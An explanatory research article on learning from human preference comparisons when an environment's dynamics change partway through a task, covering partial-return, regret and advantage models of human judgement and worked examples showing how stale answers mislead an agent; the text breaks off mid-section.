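# Learning from Human Preferences When a Task's Dynamics Change Partway Through

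## Preference learning and tasks that change partway through

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) by asking a person which of two behaviours is better. The agent stores the answers, fits a scoring function to them and practises until its behaviour scores well, so nobody has to write the scoring function in advance. This suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

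Answers take human time to collect, so the agent keeps learning from old ones. This is sensible as long as the environment responds to the agent's actions in the same way, but sometimes the response changes partway through a task. For example, a motor may lose strength, or a software service may change its commands while a program is using it. Answers from before the change may then favour behaviour that has become worse or that the agent can no longer carry out, so someone has to work out which answers are still valid.

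### The agent and its environment

The usual mathematical description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. The transition dynamics T(s' | s, a) give the probability that the agent lands in state s' after taking action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) gives an immediate score for the action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

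The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state value V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. An asterisk marks the best achievable values, which satisfy

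Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V*(s'),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. T sits inside this equation. When the dynamics change, the value of an action can change even though its immediate reward stays exactly as it was.

### From answers to a reward model

In preference learning, the environment supplies no reward, so the agent has to ask for information about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a general pattern of two alternating phases, in which the agent learns a reward function from the answers and then trains its policy on that function. Christiano and colleagues split this work into three processes that ran in parallel.

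1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which are records of states and actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments, short stretches of those trajectories, and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. This is a preference query.
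3. The system stores the answer in a database and refits the reward model to everything in the database so far.

Contractors in these experiments took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

A formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects rewards with answers. Write r̂ for the reward model, and add up its rewards inside a segment σ to get the segment's partial return R̂(σ). The probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

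P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R̂(σ₂) − R̂(σ₁))).

When two segments have equal partial returns, the probability that segment 1 is preferred is 50%. It rises to about 73% if segment 1's partial return is one point higher, and to about 95% if it is three points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

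To fit the model, the system looks for the r̂ that minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss(r̂) = − Σ [ μ(1) log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ(2) log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) ],

with the sum running over every stored answer. Here μ is the label: all its weight goes on the preferred segment, or half on each when the person calls them equal. If the model gave segment 1 a probability of 73% and the person did choose it, the penalty is 0.31; if the person chose segment 2, it is 1.31. Christiano and colleagues also allow a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip now and then however obvious the choice.

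Each entry in that sum holds two segments and a label, with no record of when the person answered or which dynamics were in force. Minimising this loss therefore treats all the answers as evidence about one fixed situation. Suppose ten early answers put clip A above clip B, something changes, and five later answers put B above A. The best fit to all fifteen gives A a two-in-three probability of being preferred. The agent goes on favouring A, and the five later answers count as errors in the fit, even though they are correct and up to date.

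How much harm this does depends on what changed and on what people judge when they compare clips. Some researchers argue that people weigh the quality of the decisions (regret) more than the reward inside the clip.

### Three things that can change

Training continually changes the agent's policy. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations and produces new kinds of segments. Old answers remain true of the old segments, but they may be little help in judging what the agent does now. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers throughout training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weak spots in the reward model. The reward model also changes, so, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, the agent trains against a shifting target even when the environment is stable. Preference learning methods already allow for these changes in the policy and the reward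 model.

The person's goal may also change, for example from the fastest delivery to the quietest one. In the MDP this is a change in the reward function r, and the old answers accurately describe only what the person used to want.

A change of dynamics alters T but not the goal, so the person wants the same thing as before but the way to get it is different. This case is awkward because the change doesn't affect all the old answers equally. Some may concern parts of the task that stayed the same, and discarding them would waste good evidence.

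The agent cannot tell from a reversed answer alone whether T or the person's wish has changed. But it also has its own record of which actions led where. A change in T shows up in that record if the agent tries the affected actions, while a change in the person's wish does not.

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) lists the elements of a reinforcement learning problem that may vary over time, including the states, the available actions, the rewards, the transitions and what the agent can observe. It separately classifies what drives the variation, which may or may not depend on what the agent does. It also shows that a changing MDP is equivalent to a fixed one with a hidden part. For example, dynamics that seem to change might be fixed if the state included the motor's temperature, which the agent cannot see. Methods that infer a hidden variable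 from experience treat the task as a fixed MDP of this kind.

### When the change comes

Much research on changing environments studies changes that happen between tasks, where the start of a new task is a natural point for the agent to start afresh. A change within a task has no such boundary. The agent is still pursuing the same goal, usually nobody announces the change, and the database ends up holding answers from before and after it.

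The pattern of change also matters. Under abrupt change, the dynamics stay the same for a stretch, called a regime, and then jump. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, give the example of network bandwidth, which hovers around one level and then shifts without warning to another. They argue that the agent cannot predict such a jump and can at best detect it and adapt.

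When a task changes gradually, there are no distinct regimes to find. Khetarpal and colleagues describe this kind of change using Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Between times t and t', the function may change by less than C|t − t'| for some constant C. An answer therefore goes out of date gradually, and no single moment divides good answers from bad ones.

Changes can also recur. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi-driving agent that meets one traffic pattern in the morning rush, another at lunch and a third in the evening. Such an agent should keep its morning answers, since it will need them again the next day.

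*Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) varies the physical conditions of simulated environments during an episode, which is one run from start to finish. The schedules include sudden jumps, steady drift, regular oscillation and random wandering. In a pole-balancing simulation, agents that could observe the pole's length scored 468 after training on the best of these schedules, against 429 after training with a length that stayed fixed within each episode. This is evidence that variety in training helps an agent cope with unfamiliar settings. But every test took place under fixed conditions, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would adapt to a change as it happens.

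### A weakening motor and a changing tool

For example, a delivery robot might have two routes to the same place, a ramp and a corridor. The corridor always takes three units of time. Each attempt at the ramp takes one unit, and a failed attempt leaves the robot where it started. With a healthy motor, nine in ten attempts succeed, so the ramp takes about 1.1 units on average, and a person who watches both routes will sensibly prefer it. If the motor then weakens during the shift and only one attempt in five succeeds, the ramp's average time rises to five units. The goal and the time per attempt are the same and only the transition function T has changed, but the stored preference for the ramp now favors the slower route.

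The cause of the weakness affects whether the change is gradual or sudden. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, separates conditions that the environment imposes, such as terrain, from conditions that the agent's own behaviour causes, such as a draining battery or a worn actuator. He expects imposed conditions to hold steady and occasionally jump, and agent-driven ones to drift. But a motor that wears a little with each climb and then burns out would show both patterns. A policy that keeps choosing the ramp would also wear the motor out sooner, making the ramp a bad choice.

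In the software case, the agent is a language model that completes jobs by calling outside tools. Each call is an action, and its result is part of the next state. Suppose a developer renames a required field while the agent is halfway through booking a trip. The call that used to return a list of trains now returns an error, so the same action leads to a different state. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses the term interface drift for such changes, where names and descriptions change but the tool still does the same thing. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), reports that examples of successful calls stored in an agent's memory become invalid, and that few systems check for this.

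Such revisions are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) traced the published versions of 515 tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The researchers then had a language model revise a set of servers in similar ways and ran agents on the old and new versions. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tools never changed during a run, so these results show that agents performed worse with revised tools but don't measure the effect of a revision partway through a task.

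*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring selective forgetting. It tested 20 language models on streams of tasks in 18 simulated applications, with 26 unannounced changes. The models could keep notes, and each change made part of the notes wrong and left the rest valid. For instance, a delivery directory might move while the delivery policy stayed the same. After the first affected task, no model had recorded more than 37.63% of the necessary updates. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74 points out of 100 over whole streams, but 39 on the tasks where a change first took effect. A language model graded the notes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the shortfall is large. The experiment did not involve human preferences, and the changes came between tasks rather than during them. It does show that current models struggle to correct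 the outdated parts of a partly valid record, which an agent with old answers about human preferences would also need to do.

### Recognising a task from little evidence

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can later identify a new one from a small amount of experience. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, a widely used method. PEARL represents what the agent needs to know about the current task as a latent variable z, a set of numbers that the agent must infer. A neural network takes in recent transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and produces a probability distribution over z. The policy receives z as an extra input. In a new task, the agent draws a value of z, acts for a whole episode as if that value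 were correct, then updates the distribution with the new transitions and draws again. The distribution narrows as experience accumulates. The tasks may differ in their rewards or their dynamics.

PEARL assumes that the task stays fixed while the agent identifies it. The agent keeps z constant throughout an episode, and the inference network ignores the order in which transitions arrived. This is harmless in a fixed MDP, where the order carries no information. But the order becomes very informative after a within-task change, and a network that ignores it will blend evidence from the two regimes into one estimate. Chen and colleagues observe that most methods of this family also assume a constant task within each episode.

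PEARL also needs a reward at every step, which a person who only compares clips does not provide. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, applied meta-learning to the reward model. They trained it on comparisons from ten earlier robot tasks so it could adapt to a new task with about a twentieth of the usual number of comparisons. Their problem statement lets the dynamics vary between tasks, but each task is a single MDP throughout. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, hold the dynamics fixed across tasks and vary only the reward.

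This work mainly aimed to discover a new goal from few human answers, so assuming a stable environment was a reasonable simplification. Relying on few answers becomes a weakness when the environment changes. An agent that learns from thousands of comparisons can tolerate a few dozen misleading ones, but for an agent that learns from forty, they may be most of the evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested an agent whose only feedback is human comparisons in a task whose dynamics change partway through.

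## What a person's comparison of two behaviours records

A stored answer shows which of two segments a person preferred, but not why. The person may have compared what happened in the segments, how sensible the agent's decisions were, or how much the agent had improved since the last time. These judgements go out of date for different reasons, so anyone reusing old answers needs an assumption, which researchers call a preference model, about what people were judging.

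### Results inside the clip

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare partial returns, and most later work has kept that assumption. With logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), their formula is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)),

where Σr(σ) is the partial return of segment σ under the true rewards. T doesn't appear in it. A person who judges this way needs to know only what each step in the clip is worth, and the answer stays true of those two clips whatever happens to the environment later.

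Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that the partial-return formula describes people's preferences poorly. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid loses one point with every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps in the wrong direction. Both have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, though most would surely pick the first. In another example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return.

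The formula goes wrong in both cases because it ignores where the agent is when the clip ends. When clips last one or two seconds, most of the consequences of the agent's behaviour come afterwards.

### The quality of the decisions

Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. When each action has only one possible result, the regret of a segment is

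regret(σ) = V*(s₀) − [Σr(σ) + V*(s_end)].

The first term is the best total the agent could have expected at the start of the clip. The bracketed part is the reward it collected during the clip plus the best total it could still expect afterwards. Suppose both grid clips start five steps from the goal, so V*(s₀) = −5. The agent that walks towards the goal ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The agent that walks away ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

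The regret model puts these numbers into the same logistic curve, with the order reversed because lower regret is better:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)).

A gap of 4 gives the sensible clip a 98% chance of being preferred, where partial return gave it 50%.

When actions have uncertain results, a good decision can turn out badly. Knox and colleagues therefore remove luck from the measure and define regret as

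regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A*(s_t, a_t).

Here A* is the optimal advantage, the value of an action minus the value of the best action in the same state. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses, but the partial return is higher if it wins.

V* and Q* both depend on T, so an answer that reflects regret also depends on the dynamics, including those in parts of the environment that the clip doesn't show. If a road collapses ten minutes ahead, the turn that leads to it becomes a bad decision, even though a clip of the turn looks the same as before.

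The delivery robot with the weakening motor shows how far the two models can diverge. Each attempt at the ramp counts as one action with a reward of −1, and taking the corridor counts as one action with a reward of −3. A person compares a clip of the robot climbing the ramp at the first try with a clip of it taking the corridor. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so someone who compares results prefers the ramp clip with a probability of 88%, whatever the state of the motor. If the motor is healthy, someone who judges decisions prefers the ramp clip with nearly the same probability, 87%, because the ramp has no regret and the corridor has about 1.9.

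With the weak motor, four in five attempts at the ramp fail. One attempt followed by the best available choice now averages 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 units, against 3 for going straight to the corridor. The ramp clip therefore has a regret of 0.4 and the corridor clip has none, so the probability of preferring the ramp falls to 40%. The clips haven't changed, and the climb in the ramp clip still succeeds. An old answer in favour of the ramp is therefore still right about which clip had the better result, but it is now wrong about which clip showed the better decision.

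Knox and colleagues point out that the regret and partial return models make the same predictions when actions have deterministic results and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories for this reason. But a long trajectory contains many decisions, and one comparison gives little indication of which ones mattered.

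### What people judged in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants watched a van make deliveries on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost one point on ordinary road and two on brick, and some cells held a coin that added one point or a roadblock that subtracted one. The researchers explained the points as dollars and had participants drive the van before asking any questions. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or who preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

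They then gave each model the true rewards and measured its average cross-entropy loss per answer on held-out answers. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Regret therefore did better, though neither model predicted individual answers with much confidence. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by always giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since every answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model.

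In another check, pairs were grouped by their difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the segment that left the van in a better position compared with where it started. The rank correlations were 0.3 or higher, which is hard to explain if people only added up the rewards in each segment.

The researchers also fitted a reward function with each model and computed the best behaviour under it. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model usually did slightly better. So the choice of model matters most when answers are scarce, as they would be soon after a change. The comparison didn't favour the regret model, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model. Without those pairs,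 the partial return model did worse than random behaviour.

But this game was deterministic, so regret equaled the drop in expected return between the start and the end of the clip. The experiment therefore shows that people look beyond the rewards in the clip, but it can't show whether they judge the decision itself or the position it leaves the agent in.

### Changing what people judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat these as separate models. They define the change in expected return as

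Δ(σ) = Σr(σ) + V*(s_end) − V*(s₀),

which credits the agent for good luck as well as good decisions. In the example of the weak motor, it still favours the ramp clip with a probability of 88%. Both clips start and end in the same places, so only the costs of 1 and 3 matter. A person who judges by expected outcomes can thus go on praising a lucky climb after climbing has become a bad idea.

The researchers tested whether they could get people to follow a chosen model without changing what those people wanted. They ran five experiments with similar delivery games and compared each group with a control group that did not receive the intervention. In the table, a p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the intervention had no effect. "Better" means the answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's did.

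| Intervention | Target model | People (target / control) | Shift in answers | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Show each clip's score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Teach people to calculate the score | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Teach people to calculate the score | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
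| Teach in one game, ask in another | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Teach in one game, ask in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant | Better |
| Reword the question, uncertain results | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significant | Better |
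| Reword the question, uncertain results | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significant | Mixed |

Researchers can display the scores only when they already know the true rewards, so the experiment that did this mainly shows that people can be influenced. Rewording the question is much easier. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage them to judge by regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They describe the effect of the wording as relatively small, and with nine or ten people in a group the details are uncertain.

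In the last experiment, the van could enter tunnels that dropped it at a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to expected outcomes, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret. This is the only one of the five experiments in which a bad decision can have a lucky result, and it doesn't settle whether people naturally judge the decision or the result.

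When the researchers taught people in one game and then questioned them about another, regret fitted the control group's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in partial return. Training people in regret made no measurable difference in this experiment. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and that people already leaned towards regret, which left less room for improvement. The control group's result supports the 2022 finding with new participants, though it comes from much the same research group and the same kind of grid game.

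Recent work has mostly built on the finding rather than tested it again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites Knox and colleagues to justify avoiding partial-return labels on short segments. *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns a policy from segment comparisons without fitting a reward model, assumes that people judge segments by something between partial return and regret. There still seems to be no large, independent comparison with human participants in a task with uncertain outcomes.

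For an agent in a changing environment, the wording of the question is worth recording with the answer. Judgements of "better decision-making" depend heavily on the dynamics, while judgements of "better immediate outcomes" depend on them less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds, since each contains information that the other lacks. In their example, judging outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judging decisions shows that buying a ticket is a mistake.

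### Improvement over the agent's current behaviour

Regret compares the agent with the best possible agent, but people who train an agent may compare it with how it behaved a few minutes ago. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a long detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

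The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the long detour. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and the first step of the third round was the same for everyone. Its average rating was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had been alright and −10.8 when it had been good. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it doesn't explain why the average rating of the same step was positive in one group and negative in the other two.

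MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

If the current policy is the best one, this advantage becomes the optimal advantage A*, which is regret with the sign reversed. With any other policy, the baseline moves as the agent learns. Suppose the robot's motor has weakened but the robot still always tries the ramp, which takes five units on average. Choosing the corridor takes three, so that choice has an advantage of +2. Once the robot always takes the corridor, its average is three units and the same choice has an advantage of 0. The motor was equally weak throughout, so the praise for choosing the corridor went out of date because the robot learned from it.

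The dog experiment only partly fits this formula. An "alright" dog that repeats its usual detour has neither improved nor got worse, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it the lowest average rating. They may have been impatient at the lack of progress, which would mean they also compared the dog with what they wanted from it. The negative rating for the "alright" dog was statistically reliable, but the difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not.

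*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to any training signal that depends on the learner's present ability, and concludes that such a signal resembles an advantage more than a fixed reward. An agent that stores such a signal as a fixed reward can unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with TAMER, an older method that learns to predict a person's ratings and picks the action with the highest prediction. They trained a robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many quick rewards, and then to move forward near a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. When the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst of rewards and so lowered the predicted rating for staying still.

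In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the agent treats each rating as an estimate of the advantage. A positive rating makes the recent actions more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, so praise can't weaken the behaviour it follows. With COACH, a robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and the results were qualitative.

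### Comparisons and stored ratings

The dog experiment measured ratings of single steps, while preference learning uses comparisons. Comparisons should be less sensitive to the agent's progress. When two actions start from the same state, the baseline cancels:

A^π(s, a₁) − A^π(s, a₂) = Q^π(s, a₁) − Q^π(s, a₂).

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers generally accept relative feedback as the more stable kind. But a comparison of Q^π values still depends on what the agent will do next. If the robot always retries the ramp, the corridor is better by 2 units, and a person would prefer it with a probability of 88%. If the robot has learned to use the corridor, a single ramp attempt is a smaller mistake, so the gap is only 0.4 units and the probability 60%.

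The order of two behaviours can also reverse with the agent's skill. A clumsy robot carrying a full glass does better to wait for the lift than to take the stairs, but a skilful robot may do better on the stairs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) models people's answers as depending on what they believe the agent can do. In its example, a person with a mistaken belief about the agent chooses wrongly between a risky action and a safe one, and the resulting policy makes the same mistake. An answer can therefore become outdated because the agent has improved, even if T has stayed the same.

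The original COACH applied feedback as it arrived and kept no database of it. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, adapted the method to neural networks, which learn more efficiently by going over stored experience many times. Their version, Deep COACH, stores short stretches of behaviour with the rating that followed. Since the policy has moved on by the time the agent reuses them, the method multiplies each stored action's contribution by

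π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s).

If the agent is now twice as likely to take the action, the action counts twice as much. This corrects for the change in how often the agent takes each action, but it doesn't change the rating. A +1 that a person gave because an action was better than a poor policy stays +1 after the agent has become much better, although under COACH's interpretation it should have shrunk or turned negative. The ratio is also only approximate, because the theory requires the agent to choose actions at random according to π, whereas Deep COACH always takes the most likely action so that a trainer can follow what it is doing.

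In two Minecraft tasks, Deep COACH learned from fewer than 100 ratings, in 10 to 15 minutes. The trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, as the advantage model predicts. Late in one task, the agent sometimes crossed a room it had learned to walk around. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to a few updates from stored experience, but they don't say whether outdated ratings were responsible. The only trainers were two of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked.

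*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses three kinds of feedback a person might give: immediate rewards, labels for correct and incorrect actions, and advantages over the current policy. It shows that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour because it ignores the discount factor, and proves that a corrected version converges for all three. The proof assumes a single fixed MDP and a trainer who responds to the agent's present behaviour, so it doesn't cover ratings from an earlier policy or an earlier T.

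*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined real-time feedback from 50 people on three games and found very different ratings for moments that looked nearly identical. The paper attributes this to inconsistency in the people's ratings. Feedback that depends on the agent's current policy would produce a similar pattern if the agent had improved between the two moments, but many of the matching moments came from the same trajectory, which left less time for improvement. When a judgement reverses, a learner therefore has to allow for noise as well as a change in the agent or the environment.

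### When the person's picture is out of date

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where people have less expertise. They designed their delivery game so that bad behaviour was easy to spot but the best behaviour was hard to work out from most positions. Regret still predicted people's answers better than partial return did, so the model tolerates some error. *SP3O* takes the objection further and argues that a person can only judge regret by knowing or estimating the advantage of each action. Under its own model, people need to understand only the part of the dynamics that the agent encounters under its current policy, and they can learn some of this from the clips.

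This assumption is much harder to meet when the dynamics change. Strictly, the values in the regret formula are the person's own estimates, which they work out roughly from how they think the environment works. Someone who doesn't know about the weak motor will still prefer the ramp clip with a probability of 87%, while a well-informed person would prefer it with a probability of 40%. The uninformed person's answer is new but reflects the old dynamics, so a database that weights new answers more heavily would give it extra weight.

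Clips can mislead people in the same way. A person who watches recordings from before the change learns the old dynamics, and the successful climb in the example looks like evidence that the ramp works. Recent clips that include failed attempts would give the person a better chance of noticing the change.

One response is to separate what people want from what they believe. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people compare the rewards in a clip plus the rewards they expect after it ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) writes the model out as

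P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic([Σr(σ₁) + V(s_end,₁)] − [Σr(σ₂) + V(s_end,₂)]).

If V is the person's own expectation, then mistaken beliefs about the dynamics affect V in the formula, not r. Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can still infer the person's goals from such choices, whatever the person believes. This is encouraging for an agent that has answers from before the change, because a change of dynamics leaves the goals intact. But a person who notices the change halfway through answering has a different V from then on, and a learner that fits a single V to all the answers will blend the two.

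Simulations suggest that inferring rewards from behaviour can fail when the method ignores people's beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) simulated a user on a grid who was wrong about what the controls did. A standard inference method failed because it treated the user's mistakes as preferences. Estimating the user's beliefs about the controls first, and then inferring the rewards, gave accurate results. These simulations used demonstrations, in which the user acts, and a comparison gives less information about beliefs than a sequence of actions does.

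People also update their beliefs gradually. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) simulated demonstrators who were still learning a grid task and compared several assumptions about them. Assuming the demonstrator had finished learning gave poor results. Assuming some learning usually did better, even when the details were wrong, and only the most badly mistaken versions did as poorly as assuming none. A person catching up with a change of dynamics is also still learning, so a rough allowance for the delay may be better than none.

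The length of that delay is unknown. Knox et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. both taught participants the rules of the game before asking for comparisons, and kept the rules the same throughout. No one appears to have changed the dynamics between two comparisons and measured how soon people's answers reflected the change.

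## How a change of dynamics turns an earlier answer into wrong evidence

Even if the person notices a change at once and answers correctly from then on, their old answers can mislead the agent. How badly they mislead it depends on what the person was judging, how many old answers there are and how the agent interprets them. A small route-finding task is enough to calculate the effect.

### A bridge that becomes a detour

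An agent at a fork, F, has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, and it loses one point per step. It can take a bridge or a road. The bridge route takes two steps, one to a point B and one from B to the goal, while the road takes four. The agent can't turn back on either route. Partway through the task, the far end of the bridge closes, and a step forward from B now leads onto a one-way detour. The bridge route then takes seven steps.

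The person compares two clips of one step each. One shows the agent entering the bridge and the other shows it entering the road.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal by the bridge | 2 | 7 |
| Steps to the goal by the road | 4 | 4 |
| Partial return of either clip | −1 | −1 |
| Chance of preferring the bridge, judging by partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Optimal advantage of entering the bridge | 0 | −3 |
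| Optimal advantage of entering the road | −2 | 0 |
| Chance of preferring the bridge, judging by regret | 88% | 5% |

Someone who judges by partial return is indifferent throughout, because both clips lose one point. Someone who judges by regret clearly prefers the bridge at first and then prefers the road even more clearly, although the reward never changed.

Neither clip contains the transition that changed. Entering the bridge still leads to B, so an agent that checked only the steps in the clips would find nothing wrong with them. To find the problem, it also has to know what happens after the clips end.

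Suppose the database holds 90 answers to this question from before the change and 10 from after it, all from a person who judges by regret. On average, about 79 of the old answers favour the bridge and almost all the new ones favour the road. A model that fits one preference to all 100 answers predicts an 80% chance that the person prefers the bridge. It rates the bridge about 1.4 points better than the road, when the bridge is really 3 points worse.

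To find how many new answers would reverse this, set the expected number of answers for the bridge equal to half the total:

0.881 × 90 + 0.047n = (90 + n) / 2.

The solution is n ≈ 75.7, so the agent needs about 76 new answers, or 0.84 for every old one. The more answers it collected under the old dynamics, the more new ones it needs. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a person would need roughly four to six minutes to give 76 answers about this one fork. Until then, the agent keeps choosing the bridge and wastes three steps on every trip. A neural network that also generalises from other answers would need a different number. If the person doesn't know about the closure, the new answers will also favour the bridge, and the agent will keep choosing it however many it collects.

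### Why planning again may not help

An agent that knows the new dynamics could keep its reward model and work out the best route again. Whether this helps depends on what the reward model has learned.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, not the reward. They find that this mistake does surprisingly little harm in a fixed task. An agent that maximises the exact advantage as if it were a reward has the same optimal behaviour as one that maximises the true reward. In their simulations, agents learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one because it already contained information about future outcomes.

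That information becomes a problem when the dynamics change. In the bridge example, the fitted function gives 0 for entering the bridge and −2 for entering the road. Every later step gets 0, since the agent has no alternatives there. If the steps of the detour also get 0, the new seven-step bridge route totals 0 and the four-step road totals −2. The agent then picks the bridge route, even though it plans correctly with the new dynamics. With the true reward of −1 per step, the totals would be −7 and −4, and the agent would take the road.

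Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation under changed dynamics as one reason to learn a true reward function. Their experiments kept the dynamics fixed, so they didn't test this claim, but the bridge calculation illustrates it. The calculation also suggests that a reward model can perform well for a long time without anyone noticing that its learned rewards depend on the old dynamics.

### Reversed, impossible and uninformative answers

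An earlier answer is stale if it is now evidence for the wrong choice or if it concerns behaviour that is no longer possible. The one-step answer in favour of the bridge is stale for the first reason, because a well-informed person who judges decisions would probably choose the road if the agent asked again.

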